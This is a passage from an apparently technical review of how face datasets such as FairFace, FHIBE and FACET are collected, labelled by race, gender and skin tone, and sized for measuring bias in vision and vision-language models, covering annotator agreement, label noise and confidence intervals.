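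In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs meant to help make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from YFCC100M, the same archive that FairFace drew on, and IBM added measurements of each face. In 2020 two Illinois residents who had uploaded pictures to Flickr sued IBM, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the set. A federal judge in Washington state ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in October 2022 because their conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The ruling therefore offers little protection to a company that measures faces in Illinois without consent.

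Hutiri and Hoag don't say why FHIBE excludes people living in Illinois, Texas, Washington and California. All four states regulate biometric data, so legal risk is the likely explanation. More than a quarter of Americans live in these states, and excluding them leaves out many of the country's Asian and Latino communities.

### Misuse and the case for collecting anyway

Anyone who can download a race-labelled face set can use it to train a program that sorts people by race. AlDahoul and colleagues, for instance, trained a VLM on FairFace to recognise race, gender and age. Researchers can use such a program to label other photographs for bias tests, but a police force could use it to pick out members of a minority in a crowd. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired image sets. The ban does not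 apply to users outside the EU's jurisdiction.

Sony tries to prevent misuse by contract. FHIBE's users may not identify the people pictured, infer their race or gender, or train AI on the images except to detect or reduce bias. Participants were also warned that someone might use their pictures for deepfakes or fake online profiles. But the restrictions hinder some legitimate tests. Read strictly, the ban on inferring gender would rule out asking a VLM for a person's gender, which Xiang and colleagues themselves did with CLIP. The terms also forbid using FHIBE to evaluate certain high-risk applications in education, work, immigration and law, where a biased system could do serious harm.

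Collecting more faces also exposes small groups more than large ones. If a tester recruits 500 people from a population of one million and 500 from a population of 100 million, a member of the smaller population is 100 times as likely to be in the set. Detailed labels add to the exposure. In FHIBE, some combinations of labels match only one image, so they are enough to single out one person's record.

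Xiang and colleagues warn that gathering more training data from marginalised groups can worsen this "hypervisibility", and they give an example of how to avoid it. Three face verification programs, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The researchers traced this to greater variety in hairstyles. A developer could make the program cope better with changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces, although the researchers needed labelled photographs of women to find the cause.

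The main reply to the privacy objection is that a VLM receives the whole face whether or not a tester records the person's race. Leaving out the label therefore prevents the tester from comparing groups without making the model fairer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* likewise treats ignoring sensitive attributes as an ineffective remedy for bias. For a company with no duty to test, not checking is the cheapest option and often the legally safest one, but it leaves people at risk, including the small groups that privacy rules are meant to protect.

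This reply is much stronger for test sets than for training sets. A useful test may need only a few thousand consenting people, whereas training a model like CLIP takes hundreds of millions of images. The reply is also a weak argument for letting anyone download the faces. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes that a trusted third party handle the sensitive data needed to monitor hiring software. A similar body could hold a face set, run the tests itself and publish only the scores for each group. The labels would be harder to misuse, but outside researchers could not inspect the photographs or check whether the labels were right.

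## How faces are labelled and how often the labels disagree

Before testers can compare groups, someone has to assign each face to a group. In most sets built from web images, strangers do this after seeing only the picture. To label FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### FairFace's voting rules

Kärkkäinen and Joo had three workers judge the race, gender and age group of each face, and accepted an answer if at least two workers gave it. If all three differed, they sent the face to three new workers, and discarded it if those workers couldn't agree either. The labels were still noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the whole set, and rechecked by hand every face where the model's label differed from the workers'.

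Kärkkäinen and Joo don't report how often FairFace's workers agreed or how many faces were discarded, but a later dataset gives a rough idea. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, 2023) had three workers label each person in a sample of captioned web images, using FairFace's seven race groups plus "other" and "unsure". All three chose the same answer for 50.9% of the people, and at least two did for 90.1%. If FairFace's workers agreed about as often, about 10% of its faces went to a second round, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded between 1% and 10% of all faces. The 1% assumes that faces on which the first three workers all disagreed were no harder than average for the next three, which is unlikely.

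The discarded faces probably include many people whose parents are of different races. Because FairFace leaves these faces out, a model that relies on features typical of each category may do better on FairFace than on ordinary users.

Disagreement over the labels of the faces that stayed in may be a bigger problem. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 39% of the people got their race label by a two-to-one vote. Under FairFace's rules, a face that one of three workers called Middle Eastern can get the same "Latino" label as a face that all three called Latino. Garcia and colleagues publish each worker's answer, so a tester can check whether a gap between groups also appears among people with unanimous labels.

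The recheck with a model is good at catching slips, such as a worker clicking the wrong button, but bad at catching mistakes that workers make consistently. If workers often labelled Filipino faces "Latino", a model trained on their answers would learn to do the same, and nobody would look at those faces again.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also tested their finished race model on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled too. On average, the model matched the workers' label for 93% of white faces, 82% of Black, 76% of East Asian, 74% of Middle Eastern, 61% of Indian, 38% of Southeast Asian and 25% of Latino faces. These figures reflect both the model's mistakes and the workers' disagreements, but they suggest that "Latino" and "Southeast Asian" are FairFace's least reliable labels.

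*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every VLM it tested on FairFace had trouble with the same two groups. It recommends reading a model's accuracy on race as agreement with FairFace's annotators, not as a measure of how often the model gets someone's identity right. When a VLM classifies a face labelled Latino as Middle Eastern, the model may be wrong, the annotators may be wrong, or the photograph may not contain enough information to tell.

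### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of matching answers can make annotators look more consistent than they are. If nearly everyone in a set is white, two people who barely look at the pictures will still agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures how often pairs of annotators agree, corrected for chance, when there are three or more annotators. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Garcia and colleagues' data, two workers picked at random gave a person the same race about 64% of the time. Most of the people were labelled White, so workers answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 39% of the time. Kappa for race was therefore (0.64 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.41. It was 0.44 for age and 0.89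 for gender.

Even the 0.41 for race may overstate how well people agree. About three quarters of the workers were American, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that their similar backgrounds raised the agreement.

Kappa also depends on which faces the annotators see. Two annotators reached 0.92 on race for *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of faces computer-generated to fit chosen race categories. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.79 for two people labelling 300 generated portraits, but only 0.46 for the Hispanic category. Generated portraits are clear and often typical of a group, so a high kappa can result from easy faces and doesn't show that annotators would agree as often on ordinary photographs.

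Some sets have no agreement figure. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had one person label perceived ethnicity and sex in *WIDER-FAIR*, then used a face recognition program's vectors to check whether faces with the same label looked alike. This check can show that the annotator was consistent, but not that others would have chosen the same labels.

### Same category names, different faces

Two datasets can differ in whom they label "White". Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with FairFace and three other datasets, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. They used four shared categories: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. For FairFace, this meant merging East and Southeast Asian faces. They apparently left out its Latino and Middle Eastern faces, since the number of images they used fits the other five groups.

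They trained a separate image classifier on 80% of each set, reasoning that it would learn whatever rules the annotators had followed. They then measured how often each classifier's answers matched the labels in each of the four sets, using the held-back 20% of images for its own set.

| Classifier trained on | BFW labels | FairFace labels | LAOFIW labels | RFW labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
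| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

The BFW classifier's accuracy was 90.3% on its own set and averaged 72.2% on the others. Random guessing among four equal groups would give 25%, so the datasets' race categories clearly overlap a lot. Part of the drop on other sets may be unrelated to race labels, because BFW has 20,000 pictures of only 800 people and the classifier may have been trained on other photographs of the people in its own test images.

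Classifiers could disagree because the annotators used different rules, or because a classifier's training set had no similar faces. To tell these causes apart, Khan and Fu split each set into three parts, trained a classifier on each part, and tested all three on the other sets. Classifiers trained on parts of one set usually agreed with each other a little more than those trained on four different sets, despite having a third of the data. On FairFace's images, for example, the average kappa was 0.60 for classifiers trained on parts of one set and 0.55 for those trained on different sets.

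Khan and Fu conclude that the annotators' rules conflict. Their evidence for this is only moderate, because three parts of one set also share the same kinds of people and photographs, which could make the classifiers fail in the same way. LAOFIW was an exception, because its three classifiers agreed with each other less than the four trained on different sets did.

BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, and Khan and Fu also found that some people got conflicting labels in picture after picture, while others almost always got the same one. Bad lighting or an odd angle in a few photographs can't explain this difference.

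The next table gives the kappa for the four original classifiers, by the label on the face.

| Label | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

FairFace has the lowest agreement in every row, even though its makers discarded the faces their workers disagreed on most. Its everyday snapshots may be harder to classify.

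The low score for white faces is surprising, because people usually find them easy to label. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), at least two observers judged the race of each of 1,919 orthodontic patients from their records. Agreement was high for African and European Americans and lower for Asian, Hispanic and Native Americans. But the observers could also see the patients' names and often relied on them. Who counts as "White" may also vary more between datasets than between observers in one country, since a four-category scheme has no obvious place for Middle Eastern people.

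Khan and Fu suspected that agreement on Black and Asian faces was high because the datasets contain a narrow range of those faces. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand, from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and travel photography, and ran the four classifiers on the photographs.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
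| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

They read this as evidence that the categories encode stereotypes. Gambians fit the stereotype of a Black person in these datasets and Ethiopians often don't, perhaps because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry and many of the images may come from the United States. If so, a test set can have many Black faces and still be a poor test of how a model treats Ethiopians.

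With 27 to 49 faces per group, a kappa could easily be off by 0.15, so the order of Ethiopians, Sardinians and Filipinos means little. The difference in kappa between Koreans and Balochi people is much too large to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect the photographs, since a travel photographer's portraits differ from pictures of a footballer. The kappas also measure agreement among four programs of the same design, not among four people.

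Khan and Fu also don't explain how they set chance agreement within a single ethnic group. In the usual calculation, chance agreement would be almost 100% for a group that nearly always gets the same label, and one stray answer among the 34 Korean faces would lower kappa to about zero. The score of 0.96 suggests that they used a fixed level instead, perhaps one in four. In that case, any two classifiers agreed on about 97% of the Korean faces and 51% of the Balochi ones.

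### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose a model's true error rates are a for group A and b for group B. Among the faces labelled A, a share p really belong to B, and among those labelled B, a share q really belong to A. The tester will measure:

- error rate for faces labelled A = (1 − p)a + pb
- error rate for faces labelled B = qa + (1 − q)b

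Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − p − q) × (a − b)

If the true error rates are 20% and 10%, and 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the tester measures 18.5% and 11.5%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. If p and q, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, add up to one, the labels carry no information and the measured gap disappears.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result that applies to any average, not just error rates. A true difference of $10,000 in recommended salaries would shrink to $7,000 in the same way. A tester who knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − p − q, but has to divide the margin of error too. A measured gap of 7 points, plus or minus 4, becomes 10 points, plus or minus 5.7.

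Labelling errors affect small groups most, because p and q are shares of the *labelled* groups. If a source has 900 white people and 100 Latinos, and annotators label 5% of the white people "Latino" and 20% of the Latinos "White", the "Latino" group will contain 80 Latinos and 45 white people. That makes 36% of the group mislabelled, and a true gap of 10 points between white people and Latinos would be measured as about 6. Drawing equal numbers from the two labelled groups afterwards doesn't help, since the "Latino" sample will still be about 36% white.

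The formula assumes that, within each true group, the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This is doubtful for faces, because annotators and models use the same features, and some of these may cause errors in both.

Label errors can badly distort a test of gender classification, because the model's answers are scored against the gender label itself. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that label errors in test data make a fairness audit unreliable. Suppose a set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the model misclassifies 60 women and 10 men, a gap of five points. Fifty of the 60 misclassified women have short hair, and the annotators also labelled them as men. The tester therefore counts those 50 answers as correct and measures an error rate of about 1% for both groups. This leaves almost no gap, although the formula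 would have predicted one of 4.8 points.

Labelling errors that are related to the outcome can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race guesses it from their neighbourhood, and the guess is wrong for 30% of the people in each labelled group. The true difference in approval rates is 40 points. The formula predicts a measured gap of 16 points, but the auditor finds a gap of 100 because the guessed race and the loan decision both depend on neighbourhood.

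Something similar could happen with photographs. Suppose 30 out of 100 people who identify as Black look white to most strangers, 30 out of 100 who identify as white look Black, and a VLM gives the favourable answer only to people who look white. The gap is 100 points using strangers' labels and 40 points using the labels people give themselves. Neither figure has to be wrong, because strangers' labels measure how people look and self-reported labels measure how they identify.

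### Perceived and self-reported labels

Strangers' labels match people's own much more often for some racial groups than for others. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites a large US health survey in which observers agreed with 98% of people who called themselves white and 96% of those who called themselves Black, but only 35% of those who called themselves Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander.

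Perceived labels often don't record that a person is multiracial. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, photographed 88 people with multiracial backgrounds and asked 499 Americans and other online workers to categorise ten faces each. "Biracial or multiracial" was one of the options, but on average it was chosen in only 10% of judgements. "Latino" was chosen in about 26%, and Black, Asian and White in around 20% each. FairFace has no multiracial category, so its workers had to put multiracial people in one of its seven groups.

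The race people see in a face also depends on where they live. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed the same 24 faces to students in Japan, Sweden and the United States. The table shows how often the students' answers matched the race that the people in the photographs had reported for themselves.

| Self-reported race | Japan | Sweden | United States |
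|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| Asian | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Black | 55% | 78% | 81% |
| Latino | 33% | 47% | 52% |

Japanese students labelled 22.5% of the Black faces Latino, and Swedish students labelled 42% of the Latino faces Middle Eastern. Osanami Törngren and colleagues link these answers to the minorities that students know, such as Brazilians in Japan and Syrians and Iraqis in Sweden. The study had only 80 students, and it offered "Middle Eastern" and "mixed" as answers although nobody in the photographs had reported being either, which made mismatches more likely. But the researchers had picked faces that looked typical of their group, so ordinary photographs might produce even more disagreement.

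Perceived labels are usually the better choice for testing whether a VLM discriminates by appearance. The model receives a photograph, which doesn't show how the person identifies, so if it recommends lower salaries to people who look Black, the relevant group is people who look Black. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) took this approach, asking raters for their first impression of whether each person was Black. Their answers matched those of a classifier trained on FairFace 94.8% of the time. A two-way question is much easier than choosing among seven groups, and a tester interested in one kind of discrimination may not need more categories. The raters should come from the place where the discrimination would matter, since a Japanese and an American onlooker may see the same person differently.

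Self-reported labels are better for testing whether a system works for members of a group. A photo app that fails for many Pacific Islanders has failed them whether or not strangers would recognise them as Pacific Islanders. Perceived labels would move most of them to other groups, where the app's errors on their photos would be hard to see. Xiang and colleagues, who asked FHIBE's participants for their own pronouns and ancestry, also argue that guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes and hurt people when the guess is wrong. This objection holds even when onlookers agree with each other. Garcia and colleagues' workers agreed well on gender, but they could choose only "man" or "woman", so no non-binary person could get a correct label.

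Self-reports also have problems. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a face recognition benchmark from videos of Brazilian politicians, using the race or colour each had declared in official election records. They warn that electoral quotas and public funding rules may influence what politicians declare. People who volunteer for a research dataset have less reason to answer strategically, but they can still understand the same category differently.

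A test set that records both self-identified and perceived race lets a tester compare results under the two labels. If a model treats people who look Black worse than people who look white, but the gap is smaller between people who identify as Black and people who identify as white, appearance is probably causing the gap. If people who identify as Latino get worse results regardless of what race strangers think they are, something other than apparent race is probably involved, such as the kind of photographs they submitted. Collecting both labels costs more, and the group of people whose labels differ will often be too small to analyse separately.

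## What broad categories hide and which finer labels exist

Even if every label is right, a broad category can hide differences in accuracy between the subgroups within it. Suppose a model classifies 95% of the "Asian" faces in a test set correctly. It may be equally accurate for every Asian subgroup, or it may get 98% right for three quarters of the faces and 86% for the rest (0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 86 = 95). The tester sees the same score in both cases, but in the second, people in the smaller subgroup are seven times as likely to be misclassified as those in the larger one.

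The score is an average, so it also changes with the mix of faces. It would be 97.4% if the smaller subgroup made up only 5% of the faces. Large differences within a category are plausible, since Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed far more often on Korean faces than on Filipino ones.

### People with no category

FairFace has no category for multiracial people, Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Yet in their FairFace paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo call it "a strong form of discrimination" when datasets leave out Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people, an argument that applies equally to the people FairFace leaves out.

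A category called "Other", like the one in UTKFace, includes people who fit none of the named categories but reveals little about them. If a model does badly on this category, the tester can't tell who is affected, and a good score may reflect only the largest group in it.

Most face sets also offer just two genders. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) added a third option in *FACET*, a Meta test set of about 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Annotators judged whether each person looked more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, or outside the gender binary, and chose the third option for only 95 people. A program that outlines people in photographs scored 63.0 on this group, compared with 72.2 on people who looked more male and 70.8 on those who looked more female. The lower score could be partly chance because the group is so small. The labels describe only how people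 look, so many non-binary people are probably in the other two groups.

### Splitting "Indian" into 36 places

FairFace has one category for Indian faces, although India has more than 1.4 billion people. In *IndicFairFace* (February 2026), Mohsin, Khan and colleagues divided this category by India's 28 states and 8 union territories. For each one, they searched Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, for Indian citizens with a connection to the place and an openly licensed photograph. They found more than 2,300 photographs for Maharashtra but only two for Sikkim, so they also ran Google image searches for phrases such as "Sikkim woman face".

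The target was 100 men and 100 women from each Indian state and union territory, or 7,200 faces. Where there were too few photographs, flipped, rotated, cropped or slightly recoloured copies made up the difference. The union territory of Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu had photographs of only 13 women, so the other 87 images of women must be altered copies. Every north-eastern state except Assam fell short of 100 for both men and women. A second version has 14,400 images, but the extra ones are recoloured copies of the same people.

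Mohsin and colleagues used half of the 7,200 faces to test contrastive models, which ranked the faces by how well they matched "Indian person". If a model matched faces from all 36 places equally well, its top 500 would include about 14 from each. The OpenCLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP models returned 40 to 50 faces from Rajasthan, but only one to three each from states such as Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim. Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Gujarat and Puducherry together supplied 45–50% of the results, compared with the 14% they would supply if all places were equally represented. Other wordings, such as "Indian citizen", gave similar results. Unlike the others, one small model, MobileCLIP2-S0, returned many faces from Arunachal Pradesh, in the north-east.

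In another test, the models had to match each face to either "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate". One version of OpenAI's CLIP chose "Indian" for 87% of the faces from Assam but only 24% of those from Nagaland. For a version of the newer SigLIP 2, the figures were 96% and 56%. MobileCLIP2-S0 chose "foreign" for every face from all 11 states in the test, so the differences between states are more informative than the percentages themselves.

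After Mohsin and colleagues adjusted the models to reduce the bias, most of them chose "Indian" for nearly every face. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the published accuracies cover only Indian faces, and a model that called everyone Indian would score 100%. One step of the adjustment also moves image vectors towards the text "Indian person", which could make a model do this.

Location is a rough stand-in for appearance. Mohsin and colleagues linked a person to a state through birth, residence, work, schooling or the constituency they represented. Someone born in Kerala who studied in Delhi could therefore count for either place. This mixing probably makes the states look more alike than they are. The Google searches could instead exaggerate the differences by returning faces that fit a stereotype of the state.

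The mix of the two sources also varied widely by state. Google supplied 94% of the photographs for Nagaland but about 5% of those for Maharashtra, so the models may have been reacting partly to different kinds of pictures. This can't fully explain the results, because Google also supplied 89% of the photographs for Puducherry, which the models favoured. The results are good evidence that these models associate being Indian with a narrow range of appearances, but they are much weaker evidence about any one state and can't show differences by caste, religion or language within it.

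### Fitzpatrick and Monk skin tones

Many testers label skin tone instead of race. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used, classifies skin by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The scale began with four types for white skin, and its creator later added two darker types, so it separates light skin more finely than dark skin. A photograph also doesn't show how easily someone burns. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, cite a finding that up to half of dermatologists use the scale to describe race or ethnicity, which it doesn't measure.

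The Monk scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colour swatches and a wider range of dark shades. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, including Monk, asked trained annotators in five countries to rate 1,515 photographs of 19 people. The annotators' combined ratings, 25 per photograph, were within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. This is a loose standard, since one step either way usually covers three of the ten shades.

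Ratings also varied by region. In a smaller test, photographers in India mostly placed one person at shades 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States chose 5 to 7 for the same person. The smaller test had only five photographers in each country, but the larger test found regional differences too. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per photograph, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three, but few testers can afford this for a large set.

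For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues had three annotators choose at least two neighbouring Monk shades for each person, and they published how often each shade was chosen. They deliberately left out race because they don't consider it clearly visible and because wrong labels can cause distress. The recorded range of shades reflects the annotators' uncertainty, but it also puts the same person in several groups. Skin tone is marked unknown for 37% of the people, and about 3% have the darkest shade among their labels, compared with 54% for shade 4.

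A person detector drew an accurate box around 85.0% of people with the lightest of the ten skin shades and 80.4% of those with the darkest, and accuracy fell fairly steadily in between. If Gustafson and colleagues had merged shades 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, the gap would have been about one point instead of 4.6, because most people have shades near the middle.

### Measuring colour from the pixels

A computer can also measure skin colour directly. It converts the pixels of the skin into three numbers: L for lightness, a for the balance between green and red, and b for the balance between blue and yellow. A common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

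ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin, and one common rule counts anything above 28 degrees as light. But the formula leaves out a, so it can miss differences in redness. Thong and colleagues therefore use lightness together with the hue angle, which runs from red to yellow:

hue = arctan(b / a) × 180/π

Suppose two faces both have L = 65 and b = 15, but a is 15 for one and 8 for the other. Both have an ITA of 45 degrees, but their hue angles are 45 and 62 degrees, on opposite sides of the 55-degree line that Thong and colleagues draw between red and yellow skin.

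In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of the faces were classed as light and red but only 6% as dark and yellow. Editing the photographs to make the skin redder without changing its lightness reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on unsmiling faces from 80.8% to 69.8%, an effect that a scale from light to dark could not capture. The editing software may have changed other details too, such as where the eyes were looking. Hue mattered less in face verification, where a program did about one point better on red skin than on yellow. That test had only 1,000 pairs of photographs, so the difference could be chance.

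Measuring skin colour avoids disagreements between annotators, but the result changes with the light and the camera. A pale person in shadow can measure darker than a brown person in sunlight. Schumann and colleagues consider such measurements less reliable than human ratings for everyday photographs, because people can allow for the lighting. The software can also be hard to check when it is proprietary, like the program *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) used to measure skin tone.

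Kärkkäinen and Joo raise the more basic objection that skin colour did not separate East Asian faces from White ones when they plotted the ITA of faces in FairFace. A model could therefore work well for White people and badly for East Asian people without a skin tone test revealing the gap. Hue may help, since Thong and colleagues found that some ethnic groups with similar skin tones differ in hue, but it still describes only colour. Kärkkäinen and Joo mention Nikon cameras that displayed "did someone blink?" when Asian users took pictures, presumably because of the shape of their eyes more than their skin.

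### Ancestry, pronouns and hair

FHIBE's participants reported their ancestry by choosing one or more of 20 subregions of the world, grouped into five regions. Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ between countries. Allowing more than one choice also accommodates multiracial people.

But ancestry doesn't fully describe appearance. "Africa" covers North African and West African ancestry, and a white South African might choose Africa, Europe or both. "Americas" could cover Indigenous people and descendants of settlers, so a tester who wants to study Indigenous people would still need a separate question.

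For gender, Xiang and colleagues asked participants for their pronouns, which people usually share more openly than their gender identity. This records how participants want to be referred to, without a stranger having to guess. But a non-binary person may use "she" or "he", and pronouns don't show whether someone looks masculine or feminine. Participants could also type their own answers to some questions, but to protect their privacy, the published data list these answers only as "Not Listed", which leaves testers with another mixed group like "Other".

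Visible traits can help explain a gap in accuracy between groups. One face detector was less accurate for people who use "he/him", and Xiang and colleagues traced part of the gap to baldness. Programs that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Developers can act on such findings more easily than on a gap between age groups.

Hair labels in FACET also show that skin tone doesn't have the same effect for everyone. Gustafson and colleagues compared people with the three lightest Monk shades to people with the three darkest. The table gives the share of people for whom the person detector drew an accurate box.

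| Hair | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Dreadlocks | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Coily | 87.3% | 80.9% |
| Straight | 84.8% | 85.6% |

Some of these groups are small. *FACET* has only 296 people with dreadlocks and 458 with coily hair across all skin tones, and probably few of those with dreadlocks have light skin. Hair type is marked unknown for 45% of the people in the set. Hair is also easy to cut, straighten or cover, so it can't replace a label for race or ancestry.

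### Whether combined groups really differ more

FHIBE records both ancestry and skin tone, so Xiang and colleagues could check whether one can substitute for the other. They tested models on seven tasks, such as finding faces and outlining people, but none of the models was a VLM. Performance differed much more between groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than between groups defined by only one.

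Some of the increase in the gap between the best and worst groups is automatic, because a group's average always lies between those of its best and worst subgroups. Splitting every group can therefore widen the gap but can't narrow it. Chance widens it further. If a model's true error rate is 10% for everyone, the measured rates for the best and worst of 50 groups of 40 people will typically differ by about 20 percentage points.

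Xiang and colleagues left out groups of fewer than ten people and counted a difference only if it passed a significance test that became stricter as the number of comparisons grew. The gaps they found are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But these precautions don't make it fair to compare the size of the gaps. A difference between small groups has to be large to pass the test. With 100 groups there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and the difference between two groups of ten people, with one score per person, could not pass even if everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. Xiang and colleagues then kept the largest gap that passed, which is likely to be an overestimate, especially when the groups are small.

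A better check would be to shuffle the skin tone labels among people of the same ancestry many times and measure the gap after each shuffle. If the real labels produced a larger gap than almost all of the shuffled ones, skin tone would explain part of the gap that splitting people into smaller groups would not.

People with lighter skin or Asian ancestry were more often in the groups with the best results, and people with darker skin or African ancestry were more often in those with the worst, a pattern that probably isn't due to chance. Results for specific combinations of traits were less consistent. One face detector did best on people with African ancestry and type II skin who use "she/her", while another did worst on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use "he/him". These results are a good reason to record both ancestry and skin tone, but they don't show how much larger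 the gaps between combined groups really are.

### How fine the labels should be

Finer labels can expose more problems, but they leave fewer faces in each group. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as a choice between representing more kinds of people and having enough of each for a statistically reliable result. Dividing FHIBE by pronouns, age and ancestry subregion gives 322 groups with a median of 31 images. Adding skin tone lowers the median to nine.

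Recording fine labels and merging them later is usually better, because splitting a broad label requires going back to the photographs or the people in them. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, suggest combining neighbouring Indian states into regions. Testers should decide which groups to merge before they see the results. Otherwise they could, even without meaning to, choose a grouping that hides or creates a gap.

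Broad categories are still worth reporting because discrimination is often based on them. An employer who avoids hiring Asian people may not care whether an applicant's family is from Korea or the Philippines. When Google Photos labelled African Americans as gorillas, an incident that Kärkkäinen and Joo mention, the label repeated an old insult against Black people in general. A contrastive model also learns from captions, which may use words like "Asian" and "Black" more often than the names of smaller groups.

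Using only fine labels can also hide a real gap. Suppose a model gets 10% of Asian faces and 6% of white faces wrong, and a test set has 1,000 of each. The tester will measure a gap of about 4 points, plus or minus 2.4. If the tester instead compares each of ten Asian subgroups of 100 faces with all the white faces, the margin of error grows to about 6 points, and most of the comparisons probably won't show a significant gap.

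Discrimination also occurs within broad categories. Schumann and colleagues cite research linking skin tone to wages, education and health within minority groups in the United States. A test that compares only Black and white people could miss that a model treats dark-skinned Black people worse than light-skinned ones. Similarly, a good score for "Asian" faces is weak evidence about Filipinos if nearly everyone in the group is Korean or Japanese. The tester can report the broad gap first, then results for every subgroup with enough people, and list the subgroups that were too small or missing.

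## How many faces each group needs

Whether a group is too small to report depends on how large a difference the tester wants to find. With a hundred faces from each of two groups, a tester can easily see that a model gets 95% right in one and 70% in the other, but can't distinguish 92% from 90%.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

Suppose a model would get 90% of Filipino women right if it were tested on all of them. On a random sample of 100, it might get 87 or 94 right, depending on which women the tester picked. The typical size of this sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of faces. Here it is 3 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many faces.

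Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when groups are small and accuracy is high, which is common in face tests. If a model were right about all 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the model never makes mistakes on this group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations with high accuracy and fewer than 50 cases, in which Wald intervals often captured the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

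The Agresti–Coull interval is a simple fix that adds two right and two wrong answers to the data before applying the Wald formula. For the women, 22 right answers out of 22 become 24 out of 26, and the interval runs from 82% to 100%. The next table gives Anglin's figures for how many cases a group needs for a 95% interval of a given width with this method.

| True accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
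|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Only faces used to compute the score count towards these numbers. If a tester wants to know how well a smile detector works on unsmiling faces, and half the people in the set are smiling, each group has to be twice as large.

A confidence interval also covers only sampling error, not any bias in where the photographs came from.

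### Finding a gap between two groups

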